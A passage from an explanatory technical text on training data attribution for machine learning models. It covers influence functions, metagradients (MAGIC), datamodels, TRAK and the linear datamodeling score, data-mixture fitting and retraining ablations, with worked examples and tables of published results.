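The formula is less accurate for removal, even in this example. It predicts that deleting the 2 raises the mean from 4 to 4.2, but the remaining nine numbers add up to 38, so their mean is about 4.22. The error arises because the formula keeps the Hessian fixed, while deleting a number removes a tenth of it. A swap leaves the Hessian unchanged here because the new number contributes as much to it as the old one did. With a real model, the two examples have different Hessians, so their contributions only partly cancel.

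### Why the derivation fails for deep networks

The derivation assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the training loss, but language model training ends well before the weights reach one. The weights would keep changing with more training, even on the same data.

The derivation also needs a convex loss, shaped like a bowl with one lowest point. A network's loss has many low regions, and in some directions it is flat or curves downwards. In flat directions the Hessian has no inverse, and in directions that curve downwards the inverse can give a prediction with the wrong sign. The usual remedy, damping, adds a constant λ to the diagonal of H. This makes the calculation stable but limits how far the predicted weights can move.

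The formula doesn't include the order of the data or the learning rate, but both matter. For example, we could estimate the mean of the ten numbers in a single pass instead, starting from a guess of 0 and moving it a tenth of the way towards each number in turn. If the 2 comes last, replacing it with 5 changes the final guess by 0.3. If it comes first, each of the nine later steps shrinks the difference by 10%, leaving 0.3 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.12. The influence function predicts 0.3 in both cases.

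If the learning rate falls from 1 to 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/10, the final guess is the exact mean, and the swap changes it by 0.3 wherever the swapped number is in the sequence. A falling learning rate may also be why early and late documents had roughly equal effects by the end of OLMo 2's mid-training. With a different schedule, a formula that ignores order could be badly wrong.

### What the formula estimates instead

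Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, measured how much these problems matter. They trained several networks, retrained them without one randomly chosen training example, and repeated this for 20 examples. They then compared the results with the influence estimates.

Most of the mismatch had three sources. Influence functions describe changes near the final weights, whereas retraining starts from the initial ones. Damping keeps the predicted weights close to the final weights. The networks also had not reached a minimum, which was the largest source of error for a small language model. The linear approximation and the error in computing H⁻¹ mattered much less.

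Bae and colleagues found that influence functions come much closer to the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Computing it involves starting from the finished model and searching for weights that slightly raise the loss on the removed example, with separate penalties for changing the model's predictions on the training data and for moving the weights. The table gives rank correlations between influence estimates and measured changes in test loss for networks that classify handwritten digits.

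| Network | Retrained from the original weights | Trained further from the final weights | PBRF |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, the measured correlation would vary by about 0.23 from sample to sample even if the true correlation were zero, so the middle column is very noisy. The first column still shows no evidence that the estimates predict the results of retraining.

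Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the effect of retraining. They argue, reasonably, that the PBRF is good enough for purposes such as finding mislabelled examples. But it is much less useful to a publisher who wants to know how a model would have turned out without a particular book.

They also argue that retraining is an imperfect standard, because further training changes a model whether or not an example is missing. That is a fair objection to comparing a retrained model with the original one. A substitution design avoids the problem, since the control run gets the same amount of training as the treated run.

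Predictions are also less reliable for groups of examples. Bae and colleagues found that the straight-line approximation got sharply worse as they removed more data. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*, report that adding up the scores of a group's members tends to underestimate the effect of the whole group. If ten articles state the same fact, removing one may barely change the model, while removing all ten may change it a lot. The sum of the ten individual predictions would then be too small.

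### Approximations for large models

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. Koh and Liang avoided forming it by approximating H⁻¹∇f with repeated Hessian-vector products, each of which takes about as long as computing a gradient. They computed this approximation once for each query (the test question or text whose outcome the team wants to explain), then scored each training example by taking the dot product of the result with the example's own gradient.

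In an early test by Koh and Liang on a convolutional network with only 2,616 weights, predicted and actual changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86. The test favoured the method because they used the 100 examples with the largest predicted influence and retrained from the finished weights instead of from scratch.

They also ran what amounts to a swap experiment on images. They used a version of the formula to make invisible changes to one of 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish, then retrained the model. For 335 of the 591 test photographs that the model had classified correctly, changing a single training photograph this way caused a misclassification. They retrained only the last layer of the network, which makes the loss convex, so the experiment shows that the formula can find effective swaps where its assumptions roughly hold.

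*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to large language models and took the PBRF as its target. It used EK-FAC, a refinement of the K-FAC approximation. K-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of the Hessian with two much smaller tables, one calculated from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its part of the Hessian has about 280 trillion entries. The two smaller tables have about 34 million entries between them and are easy to invert.

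Other methods simplify further. Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and compares the gradients of the query and the training example. TrackStar compresses the gradients to save memory, then replaces the Hessian with a matrix of how their components vary together. Scoring a large corpus still takes a lot of computation, because it requires a gradient for every training example. *Under the Influence* compared gradient similarity, TrackStar and K-FAC, and scored a sample of five million sentences instead of the whole corpus.

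### Following a swap through the rest of training

A more faithful prediction follows the change through the steps that actually came after it. Suppose a team swaps z for z′ in a batch of B examples at step s, and the run ends at step T. With plain gradient descent, the predicted change is

Δf ≈ −(ηₛ/B) ∇f · (I − η_T H_T) … (I − ηₛ₊₁ Hₛ₊₁) (∇L(z′) − ∇L(z))

where I is the identity matrix, η is the learning rate at each step and H is the Hessian of that step's batch. The gradients in the last bracket are those at step s, and ∇f is the gradient at the end. Each factor gives the effect of one later step on the original difference. In the single-pass estimate of a mean, every factor is 0.9, so the formula gives the correct 0.12 for the first number and 0.3 for the last.

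Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested such predictions against retraining. They removed one example from one step and left the rest of the run unchanged, much as Speck and Shepard did with a single row. Earlier methods assumed plain gradient descent. Deng and colleagues derived a version that accounts for AdamW's momentum and its separate scaling of each weight's update. The table gives the rank correlation between this version's predictions and the measured effects.

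| Model | Learning rate | Assuming plain gradient descent | Accounting for AdamW |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.0001 | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, continued pretraining | 0.00001 | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.000006 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 0.0000005 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimizer improved the predictions in every case, but they were still poor for Llama at the higher learning rate. A high learning rate makes each step's approximation worse, and the errors build up over later steps. In small image classifiers, predictions were nearly perfect when only a few steps remained. A swap followed for 150 steps, as in Nadkarni and colleagues' experiments on OLMo 2 7B, should therefore be easier to predict than one followed to the end of pretraining, if the swap is small.

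### Exact derivatives with MAGIC

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) gives each training example a weight w, which is normally 1; setting it to 0 removes the example. The final outcome is a function of these weights, and *MAGIC* computes its exact derivative with respect to each weight by differentiating through training. This derivative, called a metagradient, predicts how the outcome would change if that example's weight changed slightly.

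The program works backwards through training, starting with the gradient of the outcome at the final weights. It reloads the state of the model and optimizer just before the last step, works out how each example in that step's batch affected the outcome through that step, updates the gradient to apply to the earlier state, and moves back another step. Storing every state would take too much space, so the program keeps a few and recomputes the others. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) developed this procedure in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* and used it on models with up to 2 billion parameters.

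MAGIC predicts what would have happened to one specific model with the same initial weights and data order. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that if the seed can change, part of the difference between two models has nothing to do with the data, so no attribution method could predict it. Fixing the seed removes that part, so MAGIC's estimand is close to that of a swap in which the treated and control runs share a seed. To get the average effect for a training recipe, a team would repeat the calculation for several seeds.

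One difference is that MAGIC's standard prediction is for removal without replacement. To predict a swap, a team could put the replacement text in the same batch with a weight of 0, compute the derivatives for both texts, and subtract:

Δf ≈ ∂f/∂w(z′) − ∂f/∂w(z)

A more important difference is that MAGIC measures the slope at the start of the change, while the experiment measures the result of moving all the weight from one text to the other. If the outcome doesn't change linearly with the weight, even an exact derivative can give a bad prediction.

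Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing random subsets of the training data, retraining, and correlating the predicted losses with the actual ones. With 1% of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for an image classifier and 0.97 for Gemma 2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions. The best earlier method reached about 0.25 on the images, and earlier methods did no better than guessing on Gemma. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes well, while the other methods' predictions were far from the right scale.

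In later tests for *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) retrained 300 models for each amount of removed data. The table gives MAGIC's average rank correlations.

| Model | 1% removed | 5% removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Image classifier | 0.909 | 0.778 |
| 92-million-parameter language model, fine-tuned | 0.995 | 0.996 |

These results are far better than those of earlier methods, but the language-model result comes from fine-tuning on only 2,048 chunks of 512 tokens, or about a million tokens. None of MAGIC's language-model tests covered pretraining from scratch.

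Pretraining from scratch may be much harder to predict. Ilyas and Engstrom note that MAGIC needs smooth training, meaning that slightly changing the weight on an example must not change the derivatives much. Many standard training set-ups fail this condition. Training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point often fixes the problem, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data in those steps. Speck and Shepard's runs would be a demanding test for MAGIC, because a single row swapped early in pretraining eventually moved the model's weights far from the control's.

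### One question or one change at a time

For each query, MAGIC takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. If the queries are 500 test questions, one pass of MAGIC predicts how changing each of the 12.2 million sequences in OLMo 2's mid-training would affect one question. A swap directly measures how changing one sequence affects all 500 questions.

Filling the whole table would take 12.2 million treated runs, or 500 passes of MAGIC, which together use as much compute as 1,500 to 2,500 runs. A team that wants to know what affected one answer should use the derivative. If it wants to know everything that one set of articles changed, a single treated run takes less compute and doesn't rely on an approximation.

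Chen and colleagues tried to reduce the number of passes. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can compute the derivative of a weighted mixture of questions, and their algorithms choose mixtures that give as much information as possible about the individual rows. With 100 passes for 500 questions on the language model, the average correlation with retraining was 0.55, compared with 0.995 for the full MAGIC calculation. Using fewer passes is therefore useful for a rough ranking, but it loses much of MAGIC's accuracy.

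Ordinary influence functions fill the whole table using much less compute, but far less accurately. They are also poorly suited to large changes. Replacing every document that mentions France involves thousands of columns at once, and their combined effect, which a swap measures directly, can be very different from the sum of their individual cells.

### Finding documents whose role is known

Because retraining takes a lot of compute, researchers often test attribution methods on facts they planted in the training data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) introduced the Controlled Attribution Benchmark, in which Qwen3.5-4B is fine-tuned on invented facts. Some facts concern functions that always return the same value, and others are rules for sorting objects into queues. The model could have learned these facts only from the planted documents, so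 an attribution method has to rank those documents above the rest of the training data.

Earlier benchmarks differed in many ways at once, so it was hard to tell why a method failed. Yu and colleagues changed one property at a time and trained three models for each setting. When the number of documents stating each function went from 1 to 50, the share of them that EK-FAC found fell from 0.70 to 0.45. The share found by TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1. Adding irrelevant documents worded like the test questions reduced TRAK's score to zero. BM25, which only matches words, did well throughout, partly because each invented function had a unique name.

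They traced much of the failure to averaging. Only a few tokens in a document express the fact, so their scores are obscured when averaged with those of all the other tokens. The loss function makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability p, the gradient of the ordinary loss is 1 − p times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. A token that the finished model predicts with 99% probability therefore counts for only a hundredth as much as it would with log-odds, even though it may have changed the weights a lot earlier in training, when the model still predicted it badly.

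Using log-odds and keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall of the planted documents by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. In one setting with 50 documents per fact, recall for plain gradient similarity rose from 1% to 100%.

This benchmark tests whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, not whether it predicts each document's effect. If 50 documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may have almost no effect, so a low score would be correct. Yu and colleagues therefore also removed the highest-ranked documents in another benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, and retrained with eight seeds. At the largest removal, switching to log-odds increased the drop in factual accuracy from 8% to 40% for TRAK. For EK-FAC, log-odds together with the ten-token limit increased it from 30% to 46%. This is better evidence that the change helps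 find text the model depends on. Most of the benefit came from log-odds, since the token limit made little difference on FTRACE-TREX.

### When the ranking and the obvious sources disagree

*Under the Influence* tests attribution on pretraining instead of planted facts. The researchers trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that show a grammatical pattern or mention both names in a fact. They looked for those sentences among the ten with the highest influence scores for each test item. To focus on the pattern itself, they ranked each sentence by how much more it influenced the correct version of the item than the incorrect one.

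For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten examples showed the target pattern. The share was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself", although BM25 found these perfectly by matching the word. For facts, the share was at most 35% with one corpus and 26% with Wikipedia. K-FAC was the most consistent method overall, and gradient similarity was the weakest.

The results for facts are hard to interpret. In the Wikipedia experiment, the model trained without the relevant sentences failed on 261 facts that the full model knew. But its accuracy fell by only 3.2 points on 3,221 facts, a net loss of about 103, so it must have got about 158 facts right that the full model got wrong. The researchers suggest that removing some names also removed competing wrong answers. The two models also trained on their data in different orders, with only one seed, so many of the 261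 losses may be due to chance, and no ranking could find the cause of those losses.

With K-FAC, about two-thirds of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19% contained both. The ranking could be partly right, even though it looks like a failure. Sentences that mention only Paris may help a model answer a question about the capital of France, as Nadkarni and colleagues suspected in OLMo 2. Replacing those sentences and retraining could settle this in a way that inspecting the ranking can't.

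*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about evidence in general. Removing a document, changing its weight and replacing part of a data mixture are different interventions, so an estimate for one doesn't justify a claim about another. A large past contribution also doesn't mean that more of the same text would help, because the model may already have learned what it can from that text. Text that did little before may also become useful later.

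They still think attribution can improve pretraining if researchers use it to find general properties of useful data and then test those properties on new data. They propose comparing the resulting selection rules with simpler ones using the same total compute, including the compute for attribution. This is a sensible standard, because a ranking that takes as much compute as ten training runs has to be more useful than ten direct experiments. Their paper reports no new experiments.

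### Checking a ranking with a swap

Suppose a team has 200 factual questions and an influence ranking of the documents for each. For every question, the team picks the ten highest-ranked documents and ten low-ranked ones with similar length, source and word overlap with the question, then flips a coin to decide which ten to replace with random text. One treated run can include all 200 questions.

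If the log-probability of the correct answer falls by an average of 0.08 nats for the first group of questions and 0.03 for the second, the high-ranked documents had a larger effect, by 0.05 nats. The matching is important because even a poor ranking would beat random documents if it found text on the right subject. The coin flip cancels any general difference between the two runs. Documents that rank highly for several questions could still cause interference, so the team should assign those questions together.

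The experiment also tests whether the predicted effects are the right size. If the scores of the ten high-ranked documents add up to 0.02 and the measured effect is 0.08, the ranking may still be useful even though the scores are too small. Repeating the swap with 1, 10 and 100 documents per question would show how quickly the summed scores diverge from the measured effect as more documents are swapped. Swapping one document per question would require many more questions, because the effects would be much smaller.

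Published checks of influence scores mostly remove documents without replacing them. *Under the Influence* describes a check by Dai and colleagues, who examined 15 grammatical patterns in small models. They looked for influential sentences that did not contain the pattern. Removing these lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences, which suggests that the influential sentences did provide indirect evidence for the pattern. However, a random set is a weaker comparison than one matched for length and vocabulary.

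The team should also rank documents and choose questions with one control run, then measure the swap against another control run with a different seed. A document can score highly partly because of quirks of the model used to rank it, and questions that model barely answers correctly will tend to get worse in any new run, as happened with Nadkarni and colleagues' SciQ questions. If the team used the same control run throughout, it could mistake that kind of drop for an effect of the documents.

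## Datamodels fitted to many retrained models

Influence functions predict what retraining would do. A team with enough compute for thousands of training runs can instead observe the effects of retraining and fit a simple formula to the results. Ilyas, Park and colleagues did this with small image classifiers in *Datamodels* (2022). They chose a test image, drew many random subsets of the training set, all the same size, and trained a model from scratch on each. For each model, they recorded the margin on the test image, which is the score for the correct label minus the highest score for any wrong one. They then used regression to predict the margin from a list of zeros and ones showing which training images each subset contained.

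For a subset S, the fitted datamodel predicts

ŷ(S) = w₀ + Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is 1 if S contains example i and 0 if it doesn't. The regression chooses the coefficients that minimise

(1/m) Σₖ [yₖ − ŷ(Sₖ)]² + λ Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Here m is the number of trained models, yₖ is the margin of model k, and the last term penalizes large coefficients.

*Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data* used 300,000 models, each trained on half of the photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard collection with 50,000 small training photographs. The same models served for every test image, because testing a trained model on one more image takes very little compute. The total was about four million models, including those trained on other subset sizes and on a second dataset of satellite photographs.

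On new subsets, the predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99, but this figure makes the method look more precise than it is. Each actual margin was an average over 100 models trained on the same subset, and the calculation pooled all the test images, so part of the correlation comes from some images being easier than others. When datamodels fitted to 100,000 runs were compared with individual models, the rank correlation for a single test image averaged 0.32. A datamodel can therefore predict the average result of training on a subset much better than the result of one run.

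### Four documents and six training runs

Suppose a team has four documents of equal length, A, B, C and D, and trains one language model on each possible pair. Without a penalty, the datamodel that best fits the models' accuracies (invented here) has a constant of 40 and coefficients of 6 for A, 4 for B, 2 for C and 0 for D.

| Documents in training | Accuracy | Datamodel's prediction |
|---|---:|---:|
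| A and B | 51% | 50% |
| A and C | 48% | 48% |
| A and D | 45% | 46% |
| B and C | 45% | 46% |
| B and D | 44% | 44% |
| C and D | 43% | 42% |

The data can't show whether document D is worth nothing, as the fit suggests, or five points. A constant of 30 with coefficients of 11, 9, 7 and 5 gives the same six predictions. Every run has two documents, so adding 5 to each coefficient raises every prediction by 10, and lowering the constant by 10 cancels this.

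The differences between coefficients are the same in both versions. A's coefficient is 2 higher than B's, which is the average effect of replacing B with A. The table contains two such swaps, which raise accuracy by 3 points when the other document is C (from 45% to 48%) and by 1 point when it is D (from 44% to 45%).

The same is true for any number of documents. If a team trains on every subset of size k and fits the regression without a penalty,

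wᵢ − wⱼ = average over T of [y(T with i) − y(T with j)]

where T is any set of k − 1 other documents. The runs that contain both i and j, or neither, cancel out. The equation holds even if documents interact, as they do in the table, where A is worth more alongside C than alongside D. With a large random sample of subsets, it holds approximately.

A datamodel fitted to subsets of one size is a large randomized substitution experiment. Any two runs differ in that some examples are swapped for others, and the coefficients summarise the average effects of those swaps. The number of tokens and steps also stays fixed if the examples have the same length, as packed sequences do, and every run makes the same number of passes. Letting the subsets vary in size would identify each coefficient separately, but it would also mix the effect of a document's content with the effect of training for longer.

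### What the penalty adds

With a penalty, the regression selects, from the equivalent sets of coefficients, one with the smallest sum of absolute values. This puts zero at or near the middle of the coefficients. In the four-document example, 3, 1, −1 and −3 would be one such set. If most examples in a corpus have almost no effect on a particular answer, a typical example gets a coefficient of about zero. A coefficient then approximates the effect of replacing a typical example with the example it belongs to.

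That assumption is reasonable for 50,000 photographs. Ilyas and colleagues relied on it when they used their half-size datamodels to predict the effect of removing 10 to 1,280 images from the full training set without replacing them. The predictions had a correlation of 0.96 with the results of retraining, which is impressive because all the runs behind the datamodels had used the same amount of data. However, the largest removal was only 2.6% of the training set.

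The penalty also reduces overfitting. A datamodel has 50,000 coefficients to estimate, and one fitted to 300,000 models without a penalty predicted new runs worse than one fitted to 10,000 models with a penalty.

### Average performance with and without a document

Researchers can estimate counterfactual memorization, described earlier, without regression, by comparing the average performance of models that trained on an example with that of models that didn't. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) introduced this method, using 2,000 to 4,000 image classifiers per dataset, each trained on a random 70% of the data.

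The datamodels study used random subsets to save compute. Removing one example at a time requires new runs for each example, which would mean millions of runs for a dataset of 50,000. With random subsets, every run provides information about every example. If 4,000 models each train on 70% of the data, about 2,800 of them include any particular example and 1,200 don't. For a yes-or-no outcome, the standard error of the difference between the two groups' rates is then at most about 0.017.

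Because all the subsets have the same size, a subset that leaves out one example contains another in its place. In the table above, the three runs with document A average 48% and the three without it average 44%. The 4-point difference is A's coefficient (6) minus the average coefficient of the other three documents (2). Counterfactual memorization estimated this way therefore measures the effect of including an example instead of a random other one.

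Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues applied the method to text in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021). For each of three datasets, they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of roughly 2.1 million documents. They measured memorization of a document as the gain in token accuracy from training on it. The most memorized documents tended to be unusual, such as text in capital letters, tables and pages in several languages. Templated pages with many near-duplicates scored low, because the models that hadn't trained on one copy had usually trained on others.

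Tests of whether a model can recite a passage give the opposite ranking, with heavily repeated text scoring highest. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) still uses the counterfactual definition.

The same 400 models also show how each training document affects predictions of other documents. For most validation documents, no single training document had a noticeable effect. The largest effects came from near-copies. In one case, the training and validation documents were the same news article at two web addresses that differed only in "http" and "https", and training on the first copy raised accuracy on the second by 38 percentage points. When the effect was below 2 points, Zhang and colleagues could see no relationship between the paired documents. The models were trained for 60 passes over their data, so a single pass would probably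 produce even weaker effects.

### Averages over models and over training sets

Datamodels and counterfactual memorization average over seeds and over the other documents in the training set, so they describe a training recipe rather than a particular model. Lesci and colleagues call the result "architectural" memorization. Suppose training on an article raises its log-probability by 0.10 nats per token with half of all seeds and has no effect with the rest. The average effect is 0.05 nats per token, but no individual model has that effect. The average is what a developer needs when choosing data for future models, but a publisher suing over a released model needs the effect in that model.

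Averaging over training sets causes a different problem, because a document's effect in a half-size subset can differ from its effect in the full corpus. This can happen in the earlier case of ten documents that state the same fact, if we assume that a model knows the fact when it trained on at least one of them.

Each of these ten documents matters only if the other nine are absent. In random halves of the corpus, that happens about once in 512 subsets, so the ten average effects add up to only 2% of the effect of removing all ten. In random subsets of a tenth of the corpus, it happens 39% of the time, and the ten average effects add up to 390% of the effect of removing all ten. Adding up coefficients can therefore greatly understate or overstate the effect of a group, depending on the subset size.

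Ilyas and colleagues suggest that small subsets are better for finding large groups of related examples, and large subsets are better when a prediction depends on only a few examples, so they fitted datamodels at several sizes. To study swaps in a full pretraining run, a team should use subsets as close to the full size as possible, but then few runs leave out any given document, which makes its effect harder to estimate.

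### The linear datamodeling score and TRAK

Random subsets also provide a test for other attribution methods. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed the linear datamodeling score (LDS) in *TRAK*. Researchers train models on new random subsets of equal size and record an output for each model. They then add up the attribution scores of the examples in each subset and calculate the rank correlation between these sums and the recorded outputs. An LDS of 1 means the method ranks the models correctly, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

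The coefficients 6, 4, 2 and 0 in the four-document example have an LDS of 1, although four of the six predictions are wrong by a point. The score would stay the same if every coefficient were 5 higher or a hundred times smaller. LDS tests whether a method ranks the results of swaps correctly, but not whether it predicts their size. Differences between seeds also limit the score. If they cause half of the variance between runs, even a perfect prediction of the average outcome would have a correlation of only about 0.7 with individual runs.

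TRAK, which Park and colleagues introduced alongside the score, approximates a datamodel with far fewer training runs. It treats a trained network as a simple linear classifier whose inputs are the network's gradients, compressed by a random projection. Statisticians have a good formula for the effect of leaving out one example from such a classifier's training data. TRAK applies this formula and averages the results over a handful of trained models. On CIFAR-10 and a language-understanding task, it matched the LDS of datamodels while using 100 to 1,000 times less computation.

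LDS scores on generative language models have been low. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) fine-tunes the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia text. Its method's best LDS was 0.11, after a wide search over settings. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) also uses 100 half-size subsets, for models trained from scratch on about 119 million tokens. Both experiments are far smaller than ordinary pretraining.

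### Why nobody fits one to pretraining documents

Ilyas and colleagues could train 300,000 models because each took 17 seconds on one graphics processor, which adds up to about 59 days of processor time. Bordt and Pawelczyk's retraining of OLMo 2 1B took 15 days on eight faster processors. Repeating it 300,000 times on the same machine would take more than 12,000 years. Zhang and colleagues considered datamodels computationally infeasible even for their much smaller language models.

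The weak effects of single documents make this worse. When m models are each trained on half the data, the standard error of one document's effect is about 2σ/√m, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome between runs. Suppose the outcome is the log-probability of an answer, σ is 0.05 nats, and a document changes the outcome by 0.001 nats. A team would need about 78,000 models for an 80% chance of detecting that effect at the 5% level, and more to correct for testing thousands of other documents.

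Smaller models can be trained instead to save compute, if data affects them in the same way as larger ones. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training language models of different sizes on ten datasets, such as Wikipedia alone or text chosen by a selection algorithm. Across these datasets, the losses of models with 57 million parameters generally correlated strongly with those of models with 760 million, which used 175 times as much compute. This held even on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing. The correlation was weaker on two question-answering tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, for models with 40 million parameters, which used 370 times less compute than the largest.

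This is good evidence about large changes, such as replacing one source with another. It is much weaker evidence about single documents, whose effects are far smaller than the difference between Wikipedia and another source. Khaddaj and colleagues tested attribution to single examples only for image classifiers. On ImageNet, scores computed with models up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest model's outputs almost as well as its own scores did, but both LDS values were low (0.19 and 0.21). A high correlation also doesn't mean that the effects are equally large, and larger Pythia models memorized more than smaller ones.

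### CausalMix and groups of data

Grouping the data leaves far fewer effects to estimate. In *CAUSALMIX*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided a fine-tuning dataset into coding, instruction following, mathematics, knowledge and safety. They trained 512 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, each on 100,000 examples with randomly chosen shares of the five groups, and measured average performance on ten benchmarks. These runs are also substitutions, because the shares add up to 100% and raising one group's share reduces the total share left for the others.

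CausalMix models performance as a weighted sum of the logarithms of the shares, so extra data from a group helps less as its share grows. If the shares are T and the fitted weights are θ, moving a small share δ from group j to group i changes the predicted performance by about

δ(θᵢ/Tᵢ − θⱼ/Tⱼ)

For example, suppose mathematics has a weight of 2, safety has a weight of 1, and each makes up 20% of the data. Moving one percentage point from safety to mathematics raises the prediction by about 0.01 × (2/0.2 − 1/0.2), or 0.05 points. The gain disappears once the share of mathematics is twice that of safety. One version of CausalMix therefore makes the shares proportional to the weights and drops any group with a negative weight. Another predicts the results of 100,000 random mixtures and averages the 100 mixtures with the best predictions.

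The weights can also depend on the quality and difficulty of the available data, which is useful because it lets the best mixture differ from one dataset to another. Tang and colleagues present this as a way to remove confounding, but data quality couldn't have confounded the comparison because they chose the mixtures at random.

They then used the recommended mixtures to fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 examples.

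| Mixture | Ten benchmarks used for fitting | Six other benchmarks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal shares | 60.02 | 49.55 |
| CausalMix, proportional to weights | 61.84 | 49.09 |
| CausalMix, average of best 100 | 62.28 | 47.98 |

CausalMix helped on the benchmarks it targeted, but a mixture with equal shares did better on the others. All the experiments used a single seed, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance. The results suggest that small runs can help tune a mixture for chosen benchmarks, but they don't show that the mixture is better in general.

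The 512 small runs also took a lot of compute, about 4.6 times as much as one run of the 7-billion-parameter model if compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the number of examples. The method is therefore worthwhile only if a team can reuse the fitted effects. Tang and colleagues reused them with a new dataset of long worked solutions and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Without any new small runs, the recommended mixture scored 66.66 on coding and mathematics, compared with 63.80 for equal shares.

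## Removing data and training again

The most direct way to find out what a class of data does is to remove all of it, train another model and compare it with the original. Developers can use this method, called a retraining ablation, to answer questions they face, such as whether filtering out text about dangerous pathogens makes a model safer. The answer depends partly on what the model trains on instead.

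### What fills the gap

Suppose a team has 100 billion tokens, enough for a single pass, and a filter removes 10 billion of them. The team then has three options.

| Choice | Different tokens | Total tokens | Removed text is compared with |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Shorter run | 90 billion | 90 billion | Nothing, and 10% less training |
| Repetition | 90 billion | 100 billion | A second pass over some of the remaining text |
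| Fresh replacement | 100 billion | 100 billion | New text of other kinds |

A shorter run estimates what happens when a developer loses the data and can't replace it, so it combines the effect of losing that text with the effect of training less. Repeating the remaining text keeps the amount of training fixed but gives that text extra weight. This probably matters little after a small filter, since the average remaining document here appears only 1.1 times. If the filter removed half the corpus, every remaining document would appear twice. Only replacing the removed text with new text is a substitution, and it estimates the effect of the removed text relative to the new text.

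A team with no fresh data can still make a fair comparison by training a third model with the same amount of random text removed. Both ablated models then train for equally short runs, so the difference between them comes from which text was removed.

### Two early ablations

Kandpal and colleagues used a shorter run when they deleted about 30% of C4, a collection of English web pages, and trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters. They grouped trivia questions by how many relevant documents C4 contained (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), took 100 questions from each group and deleted all the documents relevant to those questions.

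Accuracy fell most on questions with many relevant documents, partly because both models did badly on questions with few and had little accuracy to lose there. The shorter training run made the second model slightly worse overall, so Kandpal and colleagues compared the models only on questions whose documents they had removed. But the shorter run could have lowered accuracy on those questions too. A better comparison would also have included questions with equally many relevant documents that stayed in the corpus. If, for example, accuracy fell by 20 points on the questions whose documents were removed and by 3 on the questions whose documents stayed, the removal would account for about 17 points.

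Still, the shorter run is unlikely to explain the large drops. Kandpal and colleagues note that even five times as much data usually improves accuracy only slightly.

For *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile. They list 88,064 steps for their models, or about 185 billion tokens, so the filtered models didn't get less training. A model had to repeat text if filtering left fewer tokens than that. Pythia's version of the deduplicated Pile had about 207 billion tokens. If theirs was similar, the model without social media, which lost 1% of the data, had enough text to train without repeating any. The model without Common Crawl, a large general sample of the web, lost 27% and would have had to repeat some of the remaining 151 billion tokens. One set of results may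 therefore mix two budget rules, one with repeated text and one without.

Removing Common Crawl lowered performance on question answering by 4.8% on average, more than removing any other source. Removing books, which were only 7% of the data, lowered it by 2.7%. Removing academic papers raised performance on academic questions by 2.2%, whereas removing Common Crawl lowered it by 5.9%. Longpre and colleagues suggest that web pages and books already cover much of the academic material. So even if removing a source has little effect, the model may still have learned from it.

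Longpre and colleagues' most useful comparison for separating content from quantity is between two filters that each kept 73% of C4. Removing the text that a classifier rated lowest in quality raised performance by 1.2%, while removing the text it rated highest lowered performance by 3.1%. Both models lost the same amount of text, so the 4.3-point difference is due either to which text they lost or to chance, since the researchers didn't repeat their training runs.

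Filtering for one property also changes others. In C4, documents with high toxicity scores were 2.5 times as long as those with low scores, so a toxicity filter tends to remove longer documents. The strictest filter removed 39% of the data and lowered question-answering performance by 2.7%, though the drop may have little to do with toxicity.

### Filtering out hazardous biology

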